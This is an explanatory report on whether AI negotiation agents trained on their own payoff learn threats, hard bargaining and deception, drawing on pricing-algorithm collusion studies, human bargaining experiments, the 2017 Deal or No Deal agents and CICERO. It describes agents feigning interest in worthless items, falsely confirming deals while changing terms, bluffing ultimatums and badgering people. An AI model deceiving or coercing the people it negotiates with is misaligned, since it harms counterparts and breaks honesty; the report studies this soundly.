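Suppose the training method compares four attempts, as it did with the lamp. In three of them, A bargains without threats and gets 5. In the fourth, A threatens and gets 6.5. The average is 5.375, so the attempt with the threat scores 1.125 above it, and the update makes the threat more likely, along with everything else A did in that attempt.

If B instead refuses and A carries out the threat, that attempt scores −1 and the average is 3.5. The attempt is then 4.5 below average, four times as far from the average as the successful threat was. Training therefore strengthens the threat only if it succeeds more than four times for each failure, which is the same 80 per cent threshold as before.

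Some versions of the method also divide each difference by the spread of scores among the attempts being compared. In this simple case, this makes a success and a failure count equally, so the threshold drops to 50 per cent. Training could then reinforce a threat that worked 60 per cent of the time, even though threatening would reduce A's average payoff from 5 to 3.5.

The update may also reinforce a threat that did no good. The buyer might open at $10 and threaten bad reviews in the same conversation, and the low offer alone might bring the price down. Over many comparisons, training can separate the two effects if the buyer sometimes makes the low offer without the threat. But if the two nearly always appear together, threats could become more frequent during training without raising the payoff.

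### Harm and trust outside the score

In the example, A's threat moves 1.5 from B to A, and A's reward counts only A's gain. If A carries out the threat, its reward counts A's loss of 1 but not B's loss of 4. A reward based on both parties' payoffs would also count B's losses.

Losing B's trust hurts A too, but usually later. Suppose A expects to make another deal with B and get 5 from it. A threat that gains 1.5 today is worth making only if it raises the chance of losing that next deal by less than 30 percentage points. A reward based only on today's talks leaves out this loss. Repeated dealings can therefore discourage threats as well as make them credible, depending on whether a threatened partner gives way again or finds someone else to deal with.

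Some rewards would go further and raise an agent's score for causing harm. Suppose A's score is its own payoff minus B's. An even split scores 0. If B gives way to the threat, A scores 6.5 − 3.5 = 3. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A scores −1 − (−4), which is also 3. A therefore scores higher by threatening than by splitting evenly, however often B refuses. Macé and colleagues describe selection by relative performance as a direct route to spite and suggest judging agents on absolute performance instead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly says that selection by relative performance could favour vengefulness and aggression.

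The deal scores described so far don't have this form. The lamp buyer gets 0 if there is no sale, whatever happens to the seller, so it gains nothing from harming a seller who has refused. A threat helps the buyer only if the seller lowers the price to avoid the harm. Evidence that competitive training produces spite would therefore not show that a deal-payoff reward produces threats.

### Punishment learned by pricing algorithms

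In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues gave an early demonstration that programs rewarded only for profit might learn to punish. They simulated two firms whose pricing algorithms repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each algorithm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each action is likely to be in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices the firms had charged in the previous period. The algorithms exchanged no messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate or retaliate.

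The firms ended up charging well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues then forced one firm to undercut the other for one period. The other firm lowered its price, and afterwards both prices climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as a "reward-punishment scheme", in which the prospect of retaliation kept prices high.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of these algorithms and found the same pattern. When one algorithm undercut the other for one period, the rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the undercut lost money in 92 per cent of them. The researchers then stopped all learning and tested whether retaliation was what kept prices high.

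In 960 pairs of firms, forcing one firm to raise its price made its rival cut its own, just as undercutting did. This alone doesn't refute the 2020 interpretation, because a punishment rule can respond to any departure from the agreed price. That interpretation is harder to reconcile with the researchers' calculation that a firm's best response to its rival's fixed behaviour would increase the firm's profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Retaliation made one brief undercut unprofitable, but a better-planned departure would usually have been profitable, and prices stayed high because the firms never tried one.

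The algorithms also did badly against a rival that actually punished undercutting. The researchers programmed an opponent to keep its price high until someone undercut it, and then to charge the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 trained algorithms, 77 per cent undercut this opponent within four periods and lost the benefit of its high price. The algorithms' tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule, since the researchers wrote two such rules by hand into tables of the same size.

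When the researchers paired algorithms from separate training runs, most of the coordination disappeared. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier seen profits drop after re-pairing, but profits partly recovered as the algorithms kept learning.

Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation in a later paper, citing how the algorithms responded to undercutting and how the high prices depended on how heavily the algorithms weighted future profits. Either interpretation is possible in theory. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms keep prices high without any punishment, and others under which they would use grim-trigger punishment.

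The high prices are well established, but the 2026 tests are strong evidence that these algorithms did not learn an effective general rule of punishment. Those tests used small lookup tables and one simulated market, so they don't establish what larger neural networks can learn. A learned price cut also would not be a threat in the sense of a conditional statement, because the firms exchanged no messages.

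Researchers could make a similar mistake with language-model negotiators. If an agent threatens its usual partner and the partner then lowers the price, they might credit the threat for a cut the partner would have made anyway. To check, they could stop the training, replay the conversation without the threat, and compare the prices. They could also test the agent with partners it had not trained with, because a threat that works only on its training partner may depend on a habit the pair developed in training.

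## When threats and hard bargaining pay among people

Rewarding an agent for its payoff teaches it to threaten only if the other side gives way often enough. Psychologists and economists have run experiments since 1960 on when people give way. Their results matter for AI agents because language models learned to converse from text that people wrote, so a model playing the other side in training may give way where a person would. Many agents will also bargain with people.

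### A gate across the road

In 1960, Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of women play a game in which each ran a trucking company. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) sets out the rules. Each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus one cent for every second the trip took. Both players' fastest routes used the same one-lane road, and if their trucks met there, one had to back up. Each could also take a long, winding road, but lost 10 cents on every trip that way.

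Some pairs had no gates. In others, either one player, Acme, had a gate that could close the main road to her rival, Bolt, or both players had gates. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road, and both players made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both players did worse, though Acme lost less than Bolt. Pairs with two gates lost the most, because their trucks stood facing each other while the costs ran up.

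In Nash's model, equal threats cancel out and do no harm, because the parties always reach a deal. These players often failed to reach one, and each standoff cost them both money. Even Acme would have earned more if there had been no gates.

A closed gate leaves Bolt worse off than if Acme had never gone into business, so it passes the absence test for a threat. But Deutsch and Krauss varied who owned a gate, and a player could close hers silently. Their results are therefore about having the means to do harm rather than making a conditional statement about it. Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, reports that they later repeated the experiment and let the players communicate. The gates did so much damage that communication made no difference, though coaching players to propose fair deals did help.

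The damage also depended on the road map. In 1966, Shomer, Davis and Kelley removed the long route, so neither player could avoid the other. According to Ramsey, having two gates didn't necessarily hurt the players in this version. They treated threats more as signals and sometimes cooperated better. Deutsch himself wrote in 1973 that the bad results were not inevitable, since people may accept a threat they regard as legitimate.

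### Threats in words

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) studied written threats among 294 participants, who played 20 short rounds with changing partners. In one version of the game, the first player could take $7 and leave the second $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player could accept the $3 or punish the first player by leaving both with nothing. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first a message of up to 140 characters.

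Messages helped the people who sent them. First players left the larger amount in 41 per cent of rounds without messages and 58 per cent of rounds with them. Just over half of the messages were threats of punishment. In the simpler of the two games, first players left the larger amount 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent of the time after any other message.

When the first player grabbed anyway, senders carried out 43 per cent of their threats, although doing so cost them money. Senders of other messages punished only 18 per cent of grabs. Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this to anger. Someone who has made a threat expects the other player to comply, so a grab frustrates them enough to pay for revenge. An agent rewarded only for its payoff would not have this reason to follow through, but people might still believe its threats because they are used to anger in one another.

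The comparison between threats and other messages is imperfect because senders chose what to write. Those who threatened more also said in a survey that they were more willing to punish unfair offers, so they may have punished more whatever they wrote. First players' expectations are better evidence. In the simpler game, first players thought punishment more likely after reading a threat than before, while other messages hardly changed their expectations.

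If the rates from the simpler game held in the version with $13 and $3, a second player who threatened would average about $9.10 a round, against $7.40 for one who sent something else. A success rate of 66 per cent would be enough here, although party A needed 80 per cent in the example based on Nash's model, because A was giving up a reliable even split and a second player has only $3 to lose after a grab. First players would average about $2.80 less when threatened. They would lose more than the threateners gain because more rounds would end with nothing for either player.

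Threats also became more common over the first half of the experiment and then levelled off. The players saw the result of every round and knew that one round, picked at random, would determine their pay. Their behaviour resembles how AI agents would behave if the argument about payoff rewards is right. However, the threat they learned to use was mild. Punishment left the first player with nothing from the round, as if the two had never met, so on the absence test it is closer to refusing a bad deal than to posting false reviews.

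People may respond even to threats that the speaker would have no reason to carry out. In *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, Croson, Boles and Murnighan used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Lies and such threats both changed players' offers and responses, in the short and the long term.

### Calm ultimatums and angry ones

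People often threaten when they are angry, which makes it hard to tell whether the threat or the anger makes the other side concede. Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues (2011), in *Hot or cold*, separated the two in three computer experiments in which participants received messages from a simulated counterpart. In the first experiment, anger won concessions because participants took it as an implied threat. In the second, an explicit threat won more concessions than anger did.

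According to Krakovsky (2012), participants in the second experiment played sellers and believed that the buyer was a person in another room. In one condition the buyer complained angrily that the seller's offer was getting on its nerves, and in the other it wrote "Take it or leave it." Over six rounds, sellers made about 15.5 of a possible 16 concessions when the ultimatum came late, and a little over 14 when the complaint came late. Both messages worked less well in earlier rounds. Sinaceur and Neale (2005) had already studied timing in *Not All Threats are Created Equal*, and Krakovsky reports their explanation that an early threat looks like posturing.

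The calm buyer seemed more in control, so sellers took the ultimatum more seriously. In a follow-up, participants also rated threatening negotiators as more likable than angry ones. Threats still had an advantage over anger in the third experiment, where participants had an attractive alternative to a deal.

These numbers don't show how much a threat adds to an ordinary polite offer, because threats were compared with anger. "Take it or leave it" is also a final offer, like the $30 limit the trained buyer claimed in the example described earlier, and a language model can make one in a calm tone at any point in the talks.

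Other studies have found benefits to anger. Neuroscience News' *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays* summarizes two studies with 396 participants, in which moderate anger drew larger concessions than no anger. PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible* covers an online experiment with 870 people about threats to walk away. The researchers reasoned that facial expressions are hard to control and therefore hard to fake. An agent that communicates only in text cannot back up its threats this way.

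### Holding out for a better price

Far more research concerns people who demand a lot and concede little. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, combined 34 studies of bargaining over a fixed surplus, with more than 7,000 participants, according to the press summary *Negotiation strategies*. Hard bargainers got better economic results, while soft bargainers did better on measures of feelings and relationships, though the researchers had only 30 of those measurements, compared with 135 of economic results.

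Hard bargaining worked best when negotiators could see each other, when the opponent was a man, when the instructions were to maximize one's own result, and when negotiators knew the range of possible deals. A lamp seller who knows that the buyer can pay up to 60, for example, can hold out for 58 without asking for too much. Soft bargainers did best when they matched the other side's concessions accurately. Soft bargaining did not outperform hard bargaining when a breakdown was likely and costly, although Hüffmeier and colleagues had expected it to.

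An ambitious opening offer has a similar mix of effects. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, analysed 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Compared with moderate first offers, ambitious ones improved the terms of the deal by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect, but they also led to fewer deals and left recipients less satisfied, with effects of about 0.4 on the same scale.

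The estimate for lost deals rests on only 13 of the study's 374 measured effects. Researchers have often left failed talks out of their results, and Petrowsky and colleagues point out that this can exaggerate the benefit of an ambitious offer. A typical reward for an AI agent doesn't have this flaw because it includes failures, as with the lamp buyer, who scores 0 for every failed purchase.

In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) had participants bargain with a member of the research team who followed a script of larger or smaller concessions. Small concessions made a breakdown more likely, mainly because they left the participant with less, not because they broke the norm of returning a favour. Participants grew angry and decided the other side didn't really want a deal. People also walked away when the 2017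 "Deal or No Deal" agents held out.

Some evidence from real markets suggests that tough bargaining pays. Advisory Board (2019) describes an experiment in which a research assistant, using the name Riley Johnson, contacted 775 people who were selling smartphones online. Riley asked them all for the same discount, in language randomly chosen to be either warm and friendly or tough and firm. The tough language got better deals. ZME Science's *Being tough rather than nice in negotiation saves you more money* notes that the tough buyers were still respectful and that every negotiation was about a single price.

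Among AI agents, by contrast, Vaccaro found that warm agents did consistently better than cold ones. An agent trained against other models might therefore learn a gentler manner than one trained against phone sellers. We can't infer much about threats from either finding, because a buyer can be firm without threatening anyone, and a friendly buyer can still hint at damage to the seller's reputation.

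### More than one issue

Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious first offers, a form of tough bargaining, had smaller benefits and smaller drawbacks as the number and variety of issues grew.

*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, combined 28 studies of talks in which both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. It compared negotiators who cared about both sides' results with those who cared only about their own. The first group argued less, solved more problems and reached deals that were better for the two sides combined, but only when their resistance to yielding (unwillingness to give up their own aims) was high or unknown.

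This is probably because considerate people who easily give in settle before finding the best trade. If an employee who badly wants time off accepts the first compromise on both holiday and pay, neither side learns that a different combination would suit both better.

This result suggests that fair agents don't have to give in easily. Stubbornness about one's own needs worked well alongside concern for the other side. Rewarding an agent only for its own side's payoff may teach it to be stubborn, but gives it no direct reason to care about the other side.

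The ability to punish can make it harder for negotiators to find trades. De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert ran two studies of this ability in *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation* and called its effects "disruptive". They expected cooperative negotiators to trust each other less and reveal less about their priorities if each could punish the other. There is less of this information to lose when people negotiate only over price.

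### Power, retaliation and face

Some experiments on one-sided threats found that they worked, although the trucking game makes threats look self-defeating. Ramsey describes a competitive game in which Horai and Tedeschi varied how credible a threat was and how large the penalty was for defying it. People complied more when the threat was more credible or the penalty was larger. In that game, one side threatened to block the other, whereas the worst results in the trucking game came from pairs in which each side could block the other.

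Unequal power also made people more likely to threaten. Hornstein (1965) had players of equal or unequal strength bargain, and strong players threatened weak ones more often. Threats became much rarer as the two sides came closer to equal strength, even when both could do a lot of harm. Ramsey summarizes this research as showing that bargaining went better when the possible harm was small and the two sides were unequally able to inflict it.

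People retaliate to save face as well as to protect their payoffs. Brown's 1968 experiment, also in Ramsey's review, found that people are more likely to hit back when they lose face in front of an audience that matters to them. A threat sent privately to a supplier's sales manager could therefore succeed, while the same threat copied to the manager's colleagues could provoke retaliation. Language-model training has usually involved two agents and no audience, so an agent trained that way would have had no opportunity to learn the difference.

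People can also respond to a threat without giving way or retaliating. Program on Negotiation's *How to Deal with Threats* cites research by Lytle, Brett and Shapiro (1999), who found that pointing out what was happening was the most effective way to get talks back on track after threats. A promise can also soften a threat. Columbia Business School describes research in which people judged a counterpart more favourably for combining promises with threats than for making promises alone. The school's explanation is that promises invite exploitation.

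### What the laboratory leaves out

For ethical reasons, researchers cannot let participants threaten to ruin each other's businesses. The harms in these experiments were a few cents of driving costs, a lost payment of several dollars or a simulated buyer's refusal. The studies provide the most evidence about final offers and much less about blackmail, false reviews or sabotage.

Participants in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues earned an average of $23.68, and giving up $3 to punish a stranger is a small loss. A supplier that turned down a contract worth a third of its revenue to punish a buyer would lose far more. When so much depends on a deal, people might give way more often, or they might fight harder because they have more to lose. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining* surveys experiments that vary the stakes, but even experiments with large stakes rarely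 put anyone's livelihood at risk.

Negotiations may also break down less often in the laboratory than outside it. Mertes and colleagues point out that some experiments penalize participants for failing to agree, or hint that they should agree. Even experienced negotiators often accept a deal that is worse than no deal. If people outside the laboratory walk away more readily, the experiments overstate how much hard bargaining earns.

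Reputation is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. Dufwenberg and colleagues gave participants a new partner each round, so nobody could build a reputation for carrying out threats or lose a customer by making them. The trucking players kept the same partner, and some improved over time, but they played for one session rather than for years. Petrowsky and colleagues cite evidence that people who dislike how a negotiation went may be less willing to carry out the deal or work with the same person again.

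### What a payoff-trained agent would learn from people like these

Suppose first that an agent's score is its share of the surplus in a single deal, or 0 if there is no deal. If gentle bargaining always gets it a deal for half of the surplus, and holding out raises its share to 70 per cent, then holding out scores higher on average as long as more than about 71 per cent of its talks still succeed (0.5 divided by 0.7). The meta-analyses suggest that they often will when price is the only issue. Such an agent should learn to open ambitiously, concede slowly and calmly announce a limit late in the talks. Since the score is the same whether or not the limit is real, many of these limits would probably be bluffs.

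The human evidence is less conclusive about threats of further harm. It suggests that such threats would benefit the person making them when the target believes them, cannot retaliate and has no better alternative. Training with a partner who can retaliate should discourage threats, since even the player with the only gate in the trucking game did not benefit from it. But an agent trained in a simulated sale where each side can only talk, trade or leave would have no retaliation to learn from.

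When an agent is rewarded over a long relationship, annoying the other side can reduce what it earns from later deals. In the earlier example, a successful threat raises A's payoff from 5 to 6.5. Suppose A expects ten deals with the same partner. Without threats, A earns 50. If A threatens every time and always succeeds, but each threat gives the partner a 6 per cent chance of leaving for good, A also earns about 50. At any higher risk, A earns more by not threatening. If the partner also sometimes refuses, threatening earns A even less.

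That calculation holds only if the partner can leave. A manufacturer that depends on one supplier's valve may resent the supplier's threats and still place the next order. In such cases, rewarding an agent over the whole relationship would do little to discourage threats, and the agent might learn to reserve them for partners who are weak or have no alternative.

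## The 2017 Deal or No Deal agents

Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI research group ran an early test of how agents rewarded for good terms bargain with people. They trained several agents to divide books, hats and balls, then paired them with online workers who thought they were talking to another person. The reward made the agents bargain harder, and one of their tactics became a well-known example of AI deception.

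### The game and the training

Two players see the same five to seven items. Each player has private values for them, with the whole collection worth 10 points. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. They negotiate by chat, and once one of them signals that they have a deal, each separately records who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items they get; otherwise both score 0. After ten turns the players may give up, which scores 0 for both.

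Pairs of workers reached a deal in 80 per cent of the 5,808 training conversations, and each worker scored 6.0 points on average. Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate these conversations and then tried two ways of optimizing it for points.

One was reinforcement learning. The agent held 4,086 practice conversations with a fixed copy of the imitation model, and its payoff was its score in the game. After each conversation, the update gave every word the agent had written a credit of

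R = 0.95^d × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score in practice so far, and d is the number of words between the word being credited and the end of the conversation. As with the lamp buyer, an above-average result makes the agent more likely to write the same words again. If the agent scores 8 when its average is 6, its closing word gets a credit of 2, but a word written 40 places earlier gets only about 0.26. This kind of training therefore reinforces opening moves slowly, whether they are high demands, lies or threats.

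With the other method, called rollouts, the agent plans before each message and needs no further training. It drafts ten messages, simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sends the draft with the highest average score. Its own network also generates the other side's messages in these simulations. If real people are less accommodating than the network predicts, the agent will overestimate the score a tough message will earn.

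### Scores against a program and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents against the imitation model and against people. In each pair of scores, the agent's score comes first, and failed talks count as 0.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Talks ending in a deal | Score against people | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
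| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation model, the agent with both methods scored almost twice as much as its partner and nearly always got a deal. Against people, it averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitation-only agent. But so many of its talks failed that its overall average was slightly lower. It would have needed deals in about 59 per cent of its talks to match the imitation-only agent's overall average.

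This agent outscored the people it faced, averaging 4.6 to their 4.2. Facebook's *Deal or no deal? Training AI bots to negotiate* reported that the agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators". However, both scores are well below the 6.0 that pairs of people averaged, because failed negotiations lower both sides' averages.

Lewis and colleagues also wrote that agents trained with reinforcement learning did better against people than agents trained only to imitate, but that is true only if failed talks are left out. When failed talks are counted, training on points with reinforcement learning alone lowered the score against people from 4.7 to 4.3, while planning for points with rollouts alone raised it to 5.2.

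### Why people walked away

The agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. According to Lewis and colleagues, people often preferred taking nothing to giving in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise. In one conversation, the agent asked for the book and the hat and offered the person the balls. The person wanted the book and offered everything else. The agent replied "Ok" but asked for the book and the hat again. This person gave in, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6.

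People were particularly frustrated when the agents opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a different offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned a pattern from the training conversations, where such phrases usually came near the end and seldom led to more haggling. The agents therefore predicted that starting this way would help get an offer accepted.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, blame the practice partner. Most of the training conversations ended in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree however bad the deal is. In one example, the partner valued the only hat at 7 points and the books at nothing, but it let the agent have the hat and all the balls, kept two books and scored 0. An agent that practises with such a partner has little reason to learn to compromise.

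A penalty for failing to agree doesn't necessarily solve this. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, trained agents on the same game with a reward of −1 for no deal. The agents still learned to insist on one offer, and they reached deals with people in only 33 or 38 per cent of talks, depending on the design. The paper explains that the practice partner often agreed after the agent insisted for a few turns, whereas people got annoyed. A penalty has little effect in training if the partner almost never refuses.

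The workers' pay may also have made it easier for people to walk away. Lewis and colleagues paid workers 15 cents for each training conversation and added 5 cents only for a maximal score, so a worker who could no longer reach that score would lose no money by refusing a poor deal. If the people who tested the agents were paid similarly, they might have been quicker to refuse than someone who needed the goods.

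Some of the failures may not have been refusals, because the two sides also scored 0 if they recorded different deals. In Chawla and colleagues' own tests with people, the records disagreed in nearly 30 per cent of cases, mostly because the model or the worker had made a mistake, and the researchers corrected the records by hand. Similar mistakes could have lowered the agreement rates in 2017, but they are less likely to explain why the agents that bargained harder had lower rates than the imitation-only agent.

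### Did the agents learn to deceive?

Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous cases" of agents feigning interest in items that were worth nothing to them. Their example is a conversation about four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued each hat at 5 points and everything else at 0. The person valued each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

The agent offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused and said the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 to the person's 6.

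The agent had asked for the books, which made giving them up look like a concession. But the only false statement in the conversation came from the person, who valued the ball at 2 points. The agent's opening demand was misleading, but it could also have been an ordinary high opening offer, or a mistake by a model that gave too little weight to its own values.

The paper doesn't report how many cases there were, how many conversations the researchers checked, or how often the imitation-only agent used the same tactic. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether pursuing points made the tactic more common. The agent in the example used both reinforcement learning and rollouts, so it may have found the tactic by planning during the conversation rather than learning it in training.

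The agents may have learned the tactic from people. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* cites this experiment as a case of agents learning to mislead from human negotiators. Facebook said that people use the tactic regularly, but also that the bot had discovered it for itself. Most of the workers were honest, which makes simple copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. A tactic that is rare in the data can still become common if the agent drafts ten messages and sends the one with the highest expected score. Plausibly, the agents learned the tactic from people, and optimizing for points made them use it more.

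Rollouts only estimate how many points each draft is likely to earn, so the agent can feign interest without working out what the other person believes. Alex Rudnicky, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point in Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate*, saying that a system could handle such behaviour "without having to truly understand" it. But *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, more confidently describes the feigned interest as the agent's "deceptive plan".

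*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* discusses a definition by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, on which a signal is deceptive if it systematically misinforms the receiver and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. A program could meet this definition without planning or intending anything, but a few examples aren't enough to show that its signals do this systematically.

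*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that knows the true facts to judge what share of a speaker's messages are deceptive. It also measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after each message. The same method could show whether people came to believe that a 2017 agent wanted the books, and whether this happened more often after reinforcement learning.

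There is better evidence for a different misleading tactic. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) looked for cases where an agent seemed to confirm a deal while changing its terms, such as answering an offer of two hats with "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats." Of the agents compared, only those that used rollouts did this. That suggests planning for points led them to choose misleading messages, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught them to.

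### Stubbornness without threats

In this game, the worst a player can do to the other is refuse a deal. Both then score 0, which is no worse than if they had never met. A refusal therefore fails the absence test for a threat, and the player who refuses also gives up whatever they could have gained from a deal.

An agent could still have threatened to do something outside the game, but its training gave it few words for doing so. The training conversations contain 2,719 different words (He et al.), and Lewis and colleagues replaced any word that appeared fewer than 20 times with a placeholder. Unless the workers often threatened one another, the agents would rarely have produced a threat for the reward to reinforce. Lewis and colleagues report no threats of further harm, but they don't describe looking for any. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how an agent built on a general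 language model would behave, since such a model has a far larger vocabulary and has been trained on text about blackmail.

Yarats and Lewis describe repeating a demand until the other side accepts as an "extortion tactic". The name is misleading because an agent that keeps asking for the same item hasn't said it will do anything if the answer is no. The agent trained much as in the first experiment repeated the same message in 12 per cent of conversations. A second agent, for which reinforcement learning could change what it chose to say but not how it worded it, did so in only 1 per cent. Since both agents were rewarded for points, some of the first agent's repetition may have come from training damaging its language. The second agent may also have made the same demand in different words, which the count would miss.

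One of their sample conversations, between two agents using rollouts, does contain an ultimatum. The agent that made it valued the hat at 6 points and each of the four balls at 1. It wrote, "I need the hat or no deal," and the other replied, "Then no deal." The first agent then asked about the balls. The other offered the hat after all, and the first agent ended up with the hat and all four balls, for the full 10 points.

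The ultimatum was effectively a bluff, since the agent kept bargaining after the other side refused. The balls alone would have given it 4 points, so it had no reason to prefer no deal. Because the talks resumed, it lost nothing when the ultimatum failed. Training on points could reinforce such ultimatums, but the agent would then be learning to bluff about walking away, not to threaten further harm.

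Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, warn that agents which blindly maximize their own reward "risk becoming coercive". Their agents could only propose, insist, agree, disagree or end the talks. In one conversation, an agent trained by reinforcement learning repeatedly demanded every item, and both sides scored 0. Kwon and colleagues call this "badgering", which describes the behavior better than "coercion" does. *What's to know?* (2018) reports the same behavior in another agent trained on this game.

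### Practising against a harder partner

Researchers still train agents, including language models, on this game, as in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025). Before language models became the standard choice, two groups tried to make selfish agents less stubborn by changing the partner the agents trained with.

Kwon and colleagues updated the partner during training. When the agent did something unfamiliar to the partner, an "expert" model trained on the full set of human conversations showed the partner how to respond, for example by disagreeing or ending the talks. In tests with 101 people, the resulting agent reached more deals than one trained against a fixed partner, and more of its deals were efficient, meaning neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. It also got better terms relative to its partner than an agent whose training alternated between imitation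 and reinforcement.

Chawla and colleagues kept the partner fixed but used a tougher one. They first trained a selfish agent against the usual imitation model, as in 2017. Then they trained a new agent against that selfish agent and ended any conversation that reached 20 messages, with 0 points for both. The new agent was still rewarded only for its own points, but it now lost them if neither side compromised. (The researchers also tested a reward that penalized unequal scores.)

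Each agent then had about 100 conversations with people:

| Selfish agent's practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Talks ending without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |

The tougher partner roughly halved the number of failed talks. People gained about 1.5 points on average. The agent's score also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. In completed deals, the agent took slightly less and left the other person with more.

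It also found some good trades. In one conversation, the person cared only about the single book, which was worth 10 points to them. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, but after the person objected, it settled for the ball and two of the three hats. The agent scored 7 and the person scored 10.

A reward for one's own points therefore doesn't always produce an agent that refuses to compromise. The 2017 agents were stubborn partly because their partner gave in. Threats could also depend on such a partner, although Chawla and colleagues didn't test this. Changing the partner doesn't always help, though. When they paired two copies of the standard selfish agent, both kept repeating their demands and reached no deal. They also tried to train one agent to deal with many kinds of partner, but the training became unstable when the partner wasn't fixed.

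## CICERO and what its honesty constraints covered

The 2017 agents learned which words to use partly from the points they scored. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at the same company, by then called Meta, presented CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The agent plays this board game of alliances and betrayals against people. The researchers used reinforcement learning only for the part that chooses moves. A separate model, trained on human conversations, wrote the messages under constraints intended to keep them honest.

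### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. On each turn the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders at the same time. Equally strong units moving to the same place block each other, so a player usually needs someone else's unit to support an attack. No agreement is binding, and players "can misrepresent their plans and double-deal", as Meta AI puts it in an introduction to the game.

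A player who takes 18 centres wins all the points. Most games end sooner, and in CICERO's games each player then got a share of the points proportional to the square of their number of centres. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59, 33 and 8 per cent. Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, two players can gain from a deal only at the expense of the others.

### From a plan to a message

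Suppose CICERO is playing England and talking to France about who should enter the English Channel. A planner first predicts what the other players will do. It assumes that each of them is trying to maximize

expected score − λ × distance from human play

"Human play" here means the orders that an imitation model, trained on recorded games, predicts for that player given the conversation so far. The planner allows for both players who follow habit (large λ) and players who calculate (small λ).

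Next, the planner picks CICERO's own orders, mainly for a high expected score but with a slight preference for orders a person might give after the same conversation. It also picks orders for France, choosing the ones that would help CICERO most among those France is fairly likely to give. The two sets of orders form the "intent".

A dialogue model then writes a message to fit the intent. If France has said it needs its fleet in the Atlantic, and the plan now sends England's fleet to the North Sea, the message might be "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then." Filters discard drafts that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would damage CICERO's position. The planner recalculates whenever CICERO sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn CICERO plays its latest plan.

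The planner learned to estimate expected score through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. In simulated games against six imitation agents, CICERO scored 32 per cent with these estimates and 26 per cent with estimates learned only from human games. But the self-play games contained no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computing power. The dialogue model learned to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games and was never trained with a reward for winning.

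### What "honest" meant

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. This depends on how they labelled the training messages.

In recorded games, what players wrote often differed from what they did. If the researchers had labelled each message with the sender's actual orders, the dialogue model would have learned that a plan to attack Norway sometimes goes with a promise to stay out of it. They wanted each label to match what the message said, so they trained another model to infer from a conversation which orders the two players seemed to be agreeing on. They left the 5 per cent of turns that looked most deceptive out of its training data, and found those turns by estimating how likely the other player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

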